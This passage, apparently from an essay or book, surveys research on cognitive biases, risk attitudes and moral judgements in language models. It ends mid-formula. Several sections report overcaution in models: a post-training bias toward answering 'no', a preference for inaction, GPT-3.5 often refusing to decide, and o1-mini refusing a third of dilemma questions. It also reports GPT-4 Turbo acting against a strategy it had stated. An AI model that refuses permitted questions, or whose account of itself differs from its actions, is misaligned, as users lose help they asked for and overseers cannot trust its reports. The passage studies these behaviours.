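The graceful stranger from the earlier example is either a ballet dancer or a shop assistant. Her description fits 80% of dancers and 2% of shop assistants, so association favours the dancer by $\log_2 40$, or about 5.3. But there are 200 shop assistants for every dancer, so the base rate favours the shop assistant by $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6. The difference of 2.3 means she is five times as likely to be a shop assistant. Without the last term of the formula, the dancer would seem far more likely.

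Word vectors can produce the conjunction fallacy too. Programs that learn them from text usually measure the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose that Linda's description has a similarity of 0.7 to "feminist" and 0.1 to "bank teller", and that those two terms have a similarity of 0.1 to each other. (The numbers are invented.) A simple way to get a vector for "feminist bank teller" is to add the two vectors, after scaling each to length 1. Its similarity to Linda's description is then

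$$\frac{0.7 + 0.1}{\sqrt{1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.1}} \approx 0.54$$

This is far higher than the 0.1 for "bank teller". Adding a detail can never make a description more probable, even if it makes the description more similar to Linda.

Bhatia (2015), in *The Power of the Representativeness Heuristic*, trained a model of this general kind on the whole of English-language Wikipedia. The model estimated probability by resemblance, which psychologists call representativeness, and it reproduced the fallacies people commit when they do this. With this shortcut, it also correctly answered many questions from large quiz databases. In *Associative Judgment and Vector Space Semantics*, Bhatia later found that the relatedness of word vectors predicted people's responses in many judgement tasks, some of them new.

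These programs made errors of representativeness without reasoning and without anyone rating their answers, so associations in text are enough to produce such errors. This doesn't show that LLMs make them the same way. An LLM can use much more than the similarity between words, and the large models that Bini and colleagues tested got the Linda question right every time. Association is also a less natural explanation for the pair of gambles, where models and people switch between a sure option and a risky one.

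### Stereotypes that survive fair answers

Psychologists measure people's stereotypes indirectly with the Implicit Association Test. Participants sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can, and they are typically much faster when "black" shares a response with "unpleasant" than when it shares one with "pleasant". Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced speed with closeness between word vectors. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019) gives the basic score for a word $w$ and two sets of words, $A$ and $B$:

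$$s(w,A,B) = \text{avg}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{avg}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

If "rose" has an average similarity of 0.4 to pleasant words and 0.1 to unpleasant ones, its score is the difference, 0.3. Caliskan and colleagues used vectors learned from ordinary web text and reproduced a range of biases that the Implicit Association Test had found in people.

Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post by one of the study's three authors, claimed that machines trained on language would inevitably take on these biases. The draft paper also had "necessarily" in its title, but the published version wisely dropped the word, since the study shows only that a standard collection of web text contains the biases, not that every collection must.

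Chatbots now mostly avoid stereotypes when a question obviously tests for them. One test describes a gathering with a British guest and a Japanese guest, and asks which is rude. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the description. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put ambiguous social questions to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which answered correctly 83% to 91% of the time.

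A less obvious test gets different results. Bai and colleagues, in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), adapted the Implicit Association Test for chatbots. They gave the model a list of words and asked it to write one of two group names after each. The score is

$$\text{score} = p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

where $p_1$ is the share of, say, unpleasant words that the model pairs with the group the stereotype links to them, and $p_2$ is the matching share of pleasant words. A model that follows the stereotype for eight of ten unpleasant words and seven of ten pleasant ones scores 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. Random pairing gives about 0. So does writing the same name every time, because one share is then 1 and the other is 0.

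Models that showed little bias on explicit tests made systematically stereotyped pairings on this one. Post-training may have taught them when not to express an association while leaving the association in place. However, the pairings might only reflect knowledge that the stereotype exists, and the prompts offer no option to decline.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) retested the pairings that had shown consistent bias, with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. Reasoning reduced the bias in some cases but not others. How strongly a model's answers show these associations can therefore depend on whether it reasons first.

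### Could language cause these biases in people?

People, including doctors, prefer a drug with a 98% survival rate to one with a 2% mortality rate, though the two are identical. The standard explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Suri and colleagues found that ChatGPT also preferred an item when the prompt described its features positively, though they argue that an LLM can't be loss-averse. It may instead have learned that words about death tend to come before words about avoiding something. Suri and colleagues suggest that if patterns in language are enough to produce the effect in ChatGPT, they might also produce part of it in people.

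The idea is interesting, but the inference is weak. People who dislike losses wrote the text, so the patterns in it may be a result of their feelings rather than a cause. A model can reproduce those patterns without having the feelings, but this doesn't explain why people dislike losses.

The similarity between people and models could also come from something more general than language. *Memory and Representativeness* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2020) explores the idea that people judge by representativeness because of how memory works. If a description of Linda brings similar people to mind, a picture of her might do the same.

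Several experiments could help to settle this:

- Offer people the same choices without words, for example by showing them tokens and then adding some or taking some away. Infants and animals could take part too. If the bias is just as strong, language isn't necessary for it.
- Teach two groups of people a new word for the same outcome, one group from sentences about danger and the other from neutral sentences. If language contributes, their choices should differ.
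- Pretrain two LLMs on the same text, except that one version lacks the passages that link talk of losses to avoidance. This would show whether those passages produce the framing effect in models, which Suri and colleagues assume.

ChatGPT is also an imperfect test of this argument because it had been through post-training. Its biases might have come from the people who wrote example answers for it and rated its responses, rather than from patterns in language generally.

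### Before and after post-training

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with versions that had been through post-training. One of their tests uses another of Kahneman's problems:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Both options risky | 20% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 |
| One option certain | 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for sure |

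People tend to choose A in the first row and B in the second, which psychologists call the certainty effect. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the second row compares $0.8\,u(4000)$ with $u(3000)$. The first row compares $0.2\,u(4000)$ with $0.25\,u(3000)$, the same two quantities divided by four, so someone may reasonably prefer A in both rows or B in both rows, but not switch between them.

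Another test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems. Some gems are transparent. Therefore some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, because the transparent gems might all be gems other than diamonds. People notice the error more easily when the argument uses made-up words such as "zints" and "thades".

The bias score is how much more often a model picks a particular answer in one version of a test than in another. If it chooses B in 90% of the questions where B is certain and in 70% of those where B is risky, it scores 0.2 for the certainty effect. For belief bias, the score is the model's accuracy on arguments where believability points to the right answer, minus its accuracy on arguments about made-up things.

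| Model | Training | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | Pretraining only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | Example answers added | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | Human feedback added | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | Pretraining only | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Example answers added | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
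| Mistral 7B | Pretraining only | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Example answers added | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

This looks like strong support for the raters, especially the jump in the certainty effect between DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003. But OpenAI hasn't published everything that differs between its models. Example answers alone were enough to raise the scores of T5 and Mistral. Results for a further bias, the decoy effect, were mixed. (In the decoy effect, adding an option that nobody should want makes a similar but better one more popular.)

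A base model can also score near zero without being rational. In the decoy tests, DaVinci almost always chose the last option, whatever it was. On the logic problems, the GPT-3 models became both more accurate and more biased. A model has to understand a question to some extent before the content can mislead it, so post-training might reveal a bias by making the model's answers depend on the question.

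When Itzhak and colleagues put a few unrelated example questions in the prompt to show the base version of Mistral the format, its certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the post-trained version's. This suggests that Mistral already had the bias before post-training. However, the other base models stayed close to zero even with examples, and the study did not determine where the biases came from.

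### Exchanging the training data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on the other's post-training data to separate the effects of the two stages. One dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with an assistant. The other, Flan, consists of more than a thousand language tasks with single answers. If the post-training data cause the biases, models trained on Tulu-2 should have similar biases whichever base model they started from. If pretraining causes them, all the versions of OLMo should have similar biases, and so should all the versions of T5.

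Chance also affects the biases, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. The researchers therefore trained each of the four combinations three times. Some biases were close to zero in one run and much larger in another, so a single run would have been unreliable.

They measured 32 biases in each model, most of them with the tests that Malberg and colleagues had written, and treated the 32 scores as a point in space. They then asked which way of grouping the points fitted better. One measure of fit, the silhouette score, compares a model's average distance from the others in its own group, $a$, with its average distance from the other group, $b$:

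$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means no separation.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Post-training data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping the models by base model fits their biases better. When an automatic method divided the models into two groups without any information about their training, the groups also nearly matched the base models. The pattern held for versions of Llama-2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another collection of conversations.

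After post-training on their own data, the two base models showed opposite belief biases on valid arguments. T5 scored 0.50, a bias in the direction we would expect from people, and OLMo scored −0.32. When the post-training data was swapped, most T5 versions stayed positive and most OLMo versions stayed negative. Evidently, pretraining on human text doesn't guarantee a human bias.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases in LLMs, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. Models built on different base models were only about 12% further apart than models built on the same one, so the groups overlap a great deal. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the experiment can't separate the effects of architecture and pretraining text.

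The exchange shows where differences between models come from. If Tulu-2 and Flan both strengthened the framing effect by the same amount, every model would show a stronger effect, but the models would still group in the same way. The two studies by Itzhak and colleagues are therefore compatible. Post-training may make many biases visible, while the base model has more influence on which ones appear and in which direction. Neither dataset involved training on people's ratings, so the jump between DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003 still needs an explanation.

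### Subtracting a bias from the activations

A bias that begins in pretraining should have some basis inside the network. Huang and colleagues looked for one in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. As Lepori and colleagues had done for probable and impossible events, they averaged the differences in activations over many pairs of prompts, here one meant to encourage a bias and one meant to discourage it. They then subtracted some multiple of the resulting vector, $v$, from the activations $h$ while the model was answering:

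$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

The larger $\alpha$ is, the stronger the push. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%.

Treating $v$ as the bias has two problems. The first version of the experiment added an instruction to think carefully to only one prompt in each pair. Probes told the prompts apart almost perfectly even in the earliest layer, because they only had to detect the instruction. In the improved version, one prompt recommends a heuristic and the other warns against it. For example, one says that past cases often predict future performance, and the other says that they don't. Probes still told these prompts apart 97.8% of the time on average. But this shows that the model represents what the prompt advises about a heuristic, which is different from representing the heuristic it uses when the prompt mentions none.

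The more serious problem is that subtracting random vectors worked about as well. Huang and colleagues tried 100 of them. For judgement biases in Llama, their own vector lowered the bias score by 0.121, and the random ones lowered it by 0.111 on average. For Qwen, the reductions were 0.120 and 0.123. They made eight comparisons, across two models and four families of bias, and none showed a statistically significant difference. In three of the eight, the random vectors did slightly better. Vectors found for one family of bias also worked about as well on the others.

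The most likely explanation is that pushing the activations in almost any direction disturbs the model enough to change its answers. In an early round of tests, models that were pushed hard could not answer questions such as what the capital of France is. The paper reports that Llama kept its other abilities almost intact, but at a much weaker setting that reduced bias by only 5% to 9%. At the settings chosen for Qwen's judgement biases, its average score on 25 other benchmarks dropped by 19 percentage points.

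Huang and colleagues think their vectors still capture something meaningful, because the vectors did 1.6% better than random ones overall. That margin is too small to show that the models use these vectors when they make biased judgements. In Othello-GPT, changing one disc in the network's internal board changed its predictions to match the altered board. This study has no comparable result, so it doesn't show that LLMs have internalised a human heuristic in the strongest sense, where an internal representation causes the bias.

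### Whose heuristics?

All this assumes that a model has one set of biases to find. But statisticians, gamblers and horoscope writers all contributed to its training text. In 2022 Jacob Andreas argued that a language model, in order to predict a document, has to infer what sort of person wrote it, including that person's beliefs and goals. On this account pretraining teaches a network to imitate many different characters, and the prompt tells it which one is likely to be speaking. We can write this as

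$$P(y\mid x) = \sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,c)$$

where $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is the continuation and $c$ is the character.

Consider the rare disease and the test that is right 99% of the time. Suppose a base model gives a 20% chance that the writer is a statistician, who would say the patient has a 9% chance of being ill, and an 80% chance that the writer is someone who would say 99%. The model will then make the human error four times out of five. If post-training raises the chance of the statistician to 95%, the model will make the error one time in twenty. It can still imitate the other writer perfectly well, but it does so less often.

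In 2023, Murray Shanahan and two co-authors applied the idea to chatbots, describing them as playing a role. They pointed out that a chatbot may not have a single fixed character. Similarly, when a chatbot picks the object in a game of twenty questions, regenerating its final answer may produce a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

This account would explain why post-training can bring out a bias without creating it, as with Mistral, because post-training selects from characters that the network already knows. It would also explain why pretraining matters in the exchange experiment, since pretraining supplies those characters. Finally, it would explain how the assistant can answer fairly when someone asks directly about a stereotype, while the network still represents people who believe it.

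But this account can be made to fit almost any result, though one finding fits it less easily. If only the choice of character mattered, asking for a different character should change the answers a lot. When Bini and colleagues asked models to act as a rational investor, the share of rational answers rose by only a few percentage points. The models may have stayed in the assistant character despite the request, or they may not know how a rational investor would answer these questions. They may also have some biases that don't depend on the character, such as a preference for whichever option comes first. The three models in Huang and colleagues' study picked the first option on opinion questions about 78% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance.

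It makes little sense to ask whether an LLM has a single set of human heuristics. A base model can write like a careful or a careless reasoner, depending partly on the prompt. A finished assistant has a narrower range, in large part because its developers trained it further.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Post-training on tasks with checkable answers rewards a model for being correct rather than for imitating the average writer. On the disease question, a grading program rewards 9% and gives nothing for 99%, however many people would have said 99%. Errors of belief should therefore become rarer, at least on problems like those in training.

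The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. GPT-4's training included mathematics problems with known answers. In tests by Itzhak and colleagues, it showed less belief bias than DaVinci-003 (0.15 and 0.41, compared with 0.20 and 0.47) and judged 84% of the arguments correctly. The researchers say they can't attribute the difference to the mathematics, because the models may differ in many other ways. Knipper and colleagues compared more similar models and found that QwQ-32B, which had been trained to reason at length, was less affected by framing than a model of the same size without that training. Bini and colleagues suggest that more data and computing power may instead have made large models more rational about beliefs, by helping them work out the true statistics.

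Training of this kind can also produce errors that people wouldn't make. A program that checks only final answers rewards "switch" in the Monty Hall problem whether the model reasoned its way to that answer or merely recognised the puzzle. It may therefore reward a task shortcut that fails when the doors hide two sheep instead of the usual goats.

Preferences are harder to correct this way. No program can mark choosing a sure $500 as right or wrong, and one that marks a single answer at a time can't detect when a model changes its preference between two versions of the same choice. Developers could reward consistency across pairs of questions, but they would still have to decide how cautious a consistent model should be. Human ratings can set that level of caution without anyone deciding on it. This may partly explain why, in the tests by Bini and colleagues, beliefs became more rational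 while choices became more human-like.

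## How do models decide when there is no right answer?

Some choices have no correct answer, such as how cautious to be with money, whether to take it now or next year, whether to share a windfall with a stranger, and whether to kill one person to save five. Together, these choices make up a style of deciding. If LLMs learn this style from what people write, their choices should resemble people's, and economists and psychologists have ways of measuring both.

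### What a refused bet reveals

Prospect theory is the account of gains and losses with which Kahneman and Tversky explained their pair of gambles. It gives a gain or loss of $x$ dollars the value

$$v(x)=\begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

For most people $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are below 1, so each additional dollar matters less than the one before. The loss-aversion parameter, $\lambda$, measures how much more heavily losses weigh than gains. If $\lambda$ is 2, losing a dollar weighs twice as much as winning one.

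To estimate someone's $\lambda$, offer her a coin toss that costs her $100 if she loses, and raise the prize until she accepts. Suppose she gives in at $200. At that point the toss is worth nothing to her either way:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,200^{\alpha}-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,100^{\beta}=0$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, then $\lambda$ = 200/100 = 2. If they are both 0.9, then $\lambda$ is $2^{0.9}$, or about 1.87. One choice can't determine all three numbers, so researchers fit them to many choices at once. When Bini and colleagues asked models whether they would risk $100 to win $110, some refused. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, that refusal shows only that $\lambda$ is above 1.1.

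People also tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are. Prospect theory replaces each probability $p$ with a weight:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\phi}}{\left(p^{\phi}+(1-p)^{\phi}\right)^{1/\phi}}$$

With $\phi$ at 0.6, a 1% chance gets a weight of nearly 6%, which would make a lottery ticket look much better than it is. The coin toss avoids this complication as long as people distort the chances of winning and losing equally.

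*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) fitted these formulas to LLMs. Each prompt describes a gamble and lists seven sure amounts, and the model accepts or rejects each amount in place of the gamble. In one example, the gamble loses $50 with a probability of 10% and $100 with a probability of 90%, so it loses $95 on average. A model that accepts a sure loss of $70.23 but rejects one of $82.29 is seeking risk, because it prefers the gamble to a sure loss smaller than the gamble's average loss.

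A competent player should switch only once as the sure losses grow. Of the nine models tested, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did this reliably. Both were less loss-averse than people and did not distort the probabilities of gains. GPT-4 Turbo gambled to avoid losses, as people do, but distorted their probabilities even more. GPT-4 avoided risk with losses too. Both models are now old, but *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), an overview, also concludes from earlier work that LLMs show risk and loss aversion to degrees that vary by model.

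When people decide how much to invest in a stock, they respond to how visually striking its price chart is, a habit that none of these parameters captures. Bini and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did this too, and more strongly than their smaller versions.

### Money later and money for others

A common formula for impatience gives a sum $x$ that arrives after a delay $d$ the present value

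$$U(x,d)=\frac{x}{1+kd}$$

where $k$ is larger for less patient people. If someone sees no difference between $800 now and $1,000 in a year, her $k$ is 0.25 per year. The formula then values $1,000 in ten years at about $286, whereas taking off a fifth every year would leave only $107. In other words, people are most impatient about short delays that start now. This is why many of them, like most of the large models that Bini and colleagues tested, won't wait a day for an extra $10 now but would in a month's time.

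Ross and colleagues offered models $1,000 after a delay of between one month and 50 years, or a smaller sum immediately. Six of the nine models failed a basic test of understanding, and four of those six, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1, sometimes preferred nothing now to money later. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed, and all three were less patient than people. It isn't obvious what patience would mean for a system with no bills or retirement to plan for, so the simplest interpretation is that the models were continuing a text about a person with those concerns.

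To measure concern for others, researchers often use the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. A standard formula for a player who receives $x$ while the other receives $y$ is

$$U = x - e\,\max(y-x,\,0) - g\,\max(x-y,\,0)$$

Here $e$ stands for envy, the dislike of having less than the other player, and $g$ for guilt, the dislike of having more. Someone who accepts 2 dollars out of 10 gets $2 - 6e$, so she should reject the offer if $e$ is more than a third. A player who is ahead and gives away a dollar shrinks the gap by two dollars, which is worth it to her if $g$ is more than a half.

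The models' choices showed more guilt and less envy than people's. The models made generous offers and accepted stingy ones, except Llama 2 13B, which rejected every offer. The envy result is easier to interpret than the guilt result, because a proposer may make a generous offer to avoid rejection rather than out of guilt.

Other early studies, which Bini and colleagues summarise, had mixed results. In 2023 Chen and others found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices were more economically rational than people's, meaning more consistent, and varied less. Someone who buys one basket of goods when another is cheaper, and then buys the other when the first is cheaper, has contradicted herself whatever her tastes are. A model can pass this test of consistency with tastes that no person has. In 2024 Mei and others reported that GPT-4 showed human-like traits in economic games. In 2025 Cook and others found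 that LLMs avoid inequality when they divide money, but that their preferences are easy to change.

### Post-training makes models more cautious

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, the largest study of models' attitudes to risk, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 LLMs five tests, repeating each test 100 times per model. Each model had to label itself as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, rate its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, divide money between realistic investments, and choose one of six gambles. The two riskiest gambles, one paying $12 or $60 and the other $2 or $70, both pay $36 on average, so only someone who likes risk for its own sake should prefer the second.

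In the remaining test, the model has $10 and can invest any part of it. The investment loses the stake with a probability of 67% and wins two and a half times the stake with a probability of 33%. The average profit on each dollar is

$$0.33 \times 2.5 - 0.67 \times 1 \approx 0.16$$

Anyone who cares only about the average should therefore invest all $10. Some models did, while others invested little or nothing. Even models from the same family could differ widely.

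Models with better safety ratings tended to be more cautious. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether one causes the other by giving five models, including GPT-4o, further training to be harmless, helpful and honest. For every 10% increase in a model's ethics score, its appetite for risk fell by 2% to 8%.

*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes giving a small Mistral model additional training on at most 180 pairs of good and bad answers. The model could then invest part of $10, with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it.

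| Additional training | Average investment |
|---|---|
| None | $6.98 |
| Harmlessness | $5.00 |
| Helpfulness | $4.98 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty | $1.82 |

The version trained on all three also put only 4% of its money into American shares when the prompt described returns in recessions, compared with 43% for the original. When the researchers told every version to love risk, this one still invested the least.

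Part of this change may not be about risk. The bet in the table makes no profit on average, so a consistently risk-averse investor should invest nothing. The version trained to be harmless invested exactly $5 in all 100 runs, which looks more like choosing a middle amount than like an attitude to risk. The researchers also had the models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and predict changes in investment, on a scale from −1 to 1. The original averaged 0.124 and the version trained on all three qualities averaged 0.001. Since zero can mean either "no change" or "no information", a model that had only become noncommittal would get a similar score.

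But splitting the difference doesn't explain an average of $1.82. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that training on questions about helpfulness and honesty made the model invest less, even though the questions had nothing to do with risk. This fits the idea that post-training selects a character from the many that a model can imitate. A few dozen examples of a careful assistant may be enough to bring out a character who is also careful with money.

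### More altruistic than people, but less willing to act

Models' moral choices show a similar caution. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. In some prompts they asked the models for advice, and in others they asked them to answer as a study participant would.

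Some of the dilemmas set self-interest against the greater good, and on these the models were more altruistic than the participants. Both groups were only answering questions and had nothing to lose by choosing the altruistic option, so the difference still needs an explanation.

In the other dilemmas, a moral rule conflicted with the balance of costs and benefits. People often judge harm they cause by acting as worse than equal harm they allow by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. The models had a stronger omission bias than the participants and usually recommended doing nothing.

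A second study with 490 people, which the researchers preregistered, found the same omission bias. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", which people did not. To see how researchers can separate the two biases, imagine asking a model many times whether to report a dishonest colleague (the numbers are invented):

| Question | Answers "no" | Recommends silence |
|---|---|---|
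| Should I report my colleague? | 80% | 80% |
| Should I keep quiet about my colleague? | 60% | 40% |
| Average | 70% | 60% |

Overall, the model recommends silence more often than reporting, but its advice also depends on how the question is worded. It recommends silence 80% of the time when "no" means staying silent, but only 40% of the time when "no" means reporting. The two figures would be the same if the model had no bias towards answering "no".

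Models probably didn't pick up this habit from people's writing, because people don't share it. Post-training is a more plausible source, since it teaches models to turn down harmful requests. A user who asks a question only once can't notice the habit. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maier warns against relying on such advice uncritically, partly because models are good at giving answers that seem compelling.

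### Trolleys and footbridges

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a track where it would kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man in front of it. A utilitarian would act in both cases because fewer people would die, while a deontologist, who follows rules such as one against killing, may refuse.

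*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put both questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, 1,000 times each. OpenAI had trained o1-mini to reason before answering.

| Should I do it? | GPT-4o, lever | o1-mini, lever | GPT-4o, push | o1-mini, push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 41.5% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 40.1% |
| No | 30.7% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 19.4% |
| No clear answer | 26.1% | 0.7% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
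| Refused to answer | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 33.1% |

GPT-4o and o1-mini come from the same company, but GPT-4o never recommended pushing the man, while o1-mini recommended it twice as often as it advised against it.

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, tested LLMs as aids to legal decisions on the trolley problem and similar dilemmas, and found a pronounced mismatch between GPT models and people. The abstract of the journal version, reprinted by the economist Alvin Roth (2026) in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, describes how the models differed. GPT-3.5 often refused to decide. GPT-4 was outright utilitarian and essentially ignored an instruction to decide on deontological grounds. o3-mini followed that instruction but didn't balance the two approaches when told to. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral NeMo leaned strongly towards utilitarian answers whatever the instructions,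 while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded to instructions the most. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came closest to people.

GPT-4 usually preferred inaction in the study by Cheung and colleagues, but here it was utilitarian, which in the trolley problem means acting. The findings don't strictly contradict each other, because in some dilemmas doing nothing also saves the most people. One study also asked for everyday advice, while the other asked for help with legal decisions. And the trolley problem is so famous that a model may have a stock answer to it. But neither finding is a good guide to what GPT-4 would say about a new dilemma.

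Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements. They conclude that earlier findings about LLMs' moral judgements don't hold up. This is a serious problem for studies that used a single format, but less so for Cheung and colleagues, who varied the wording of their questions and measured its effect.

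How researchers treat refusals can also affect the result. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same dilemmas that people had answered. When a model responded that an AI has no moral preferences, the researchers asked it again to choose an option. This makes the answers comparable with people's, but an ordinary user might have accepted the refusal.

Some moral preferences are more stable. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) asked four early models whom a self-driving car should save. Like people, they mostly favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but they were more uncompromising. *The Morality of Probability* (O'Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues, 2025) had six American and Chinese models rate five possible outcomes for each of 18 dilemmas. All six rated outcomes based on care and virtue highest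 and libertarian ones low. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and outcomes, so it may have made the libertarian ones sound less appealing.

Models also respond to the circumstances of a dilemma. In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) varied the consequences, emotions and relationships in moral dilemmas. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break a rule, but the changes with the most influence differed between models and people. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 real dilemmas and many people's judgements of each. Models reproduced the spread of human opinion only where people largely agreed.

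### Does a model keep its style?

Asking a model to change its attitude to risk often does little. Ross and colleagues told GPT-4 to seek risks or to avoid them, and its choices over gains barely changed. When they told it not to avoid risk, its choices over losses moved in the wrong direction. One example of the behaviour they wanted worked better, but two examples, one with a gain and one with a loss, seemed to confuse it.

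GPT-4 became less loss-averse when it played a teenager, and slightly less loss-averse when it played a senior citizen. But when it gave advice, it recommended that senior citizens be less loss-averse than teenagers or middle-aged people. A model's advice may therefore be a poor guide to what it would decide itself.

A model's description of itself is somewhat more informative. In the earlier version of their study, of 30 models, Ouyang and colleagues found that models that called themselves risk-loving invested about $1.55 more of their $10 than the others. Models that invested more of $10 also tended to invest more of $100 and $500, although the ranking at $10 explained only about half of the variation in the later rankings. Ross and colleagues, however, saw GPT-4 Turbo state a strategy for dealing with losses and then take more risk than the strategy allowed.

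All of these are single decisions. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models and 100 people longer tasks, in which information arrives step by step. In one, the player flies a drone across a grid with walls and a hidden wind. In another, the player watches a patient's vital signs change and decides how urgent the case is. In the third, the player invests in a changing market.

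A model might fly recklessly because it likes risk or because it hasn't noticed the danger. To tell these apart, Sun and colleagues asked each player to rate the danger from 0 to 100 and sorted the decisions into five grades, from 1 for the most cautious to 5 for the boldest. They then estimated the average grade $E(x)$ that a player chooses at each level of perceived danger $x$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and averaged over all levels:

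$$A=\int_0^1 E(x)\,dx$$

Two players who see the same danger but act differently get different scores. A player scores 3 if their grade falls steadily from 5 when things look safe to 1 when they look as dangerous as possible.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most cautious of the six with patients and money but the boldest with the drone. It was also the least consistent when it repeated a task. At similar levels of perceived danger, it chose its most common grade 80% of the time on average, compared with almost 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

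This is the best evidence so far that a model can have a general attitude to risk, but the tasks also measure other things. The drone score compares sideways corrections with forward moves, so it partly reflects how well a model navigates. Players rated the drone's danger only after the flight, when they knew how it had gone. The medical task penalises underestimating an emergency more than overestimating one, so some of the caution there comes from following the rules. The rankings agree perfectly only when Grok 4 is left out.

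Sun and colleagues found that people ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models clustered near the human average. They attribute this to post-training, which they think averages over many people's preferences. That may be right and would fit the narrower variation that Chen and others found in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But six models would probably cover a smaller range than 100 people even if both came from the same distribution, so the comparison needs many more models. Ouyang and colleagues tested 50 models, which ranged from investing nothing to investing everything.

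## What worldview do models express, and where does it come from?

People's decisions depend on what they believe about the world as well as on how willing they are to take risks. Someone who thinks most strangers are honest is more likely to lend them a ladder than an equally cautious neighbour who doesn't share that belief. Social scientists measure such beliefs with surveys, and researchers now give the same surveys to LLMs.

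### Giving a human survey to a model

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a typical procedure in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. In each prompt, they introduced a global study of what people value in life, told the model to reply only with a number, and asked how justifiable one action, such as divorce, was on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They ran the whole survey 20 times per model and averaged the answers.

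Their questions came from the World Values Survey, which researchers have used since 1981 to ask people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its results to map the world's cultures on two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. People at the traditional end say God is very important in their lives, take great pride in their nationality and object to abortion. The horizontal axis runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which include trust in other people and tolerance of homosexuality.

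Ten of the survey's questions determine a country's place on the map, as *ai values*, a programming project that gives them to LLMs, explains. Roughly speaking, the position on each axis is a weighted sum:

$$\text{position} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i z_i$$

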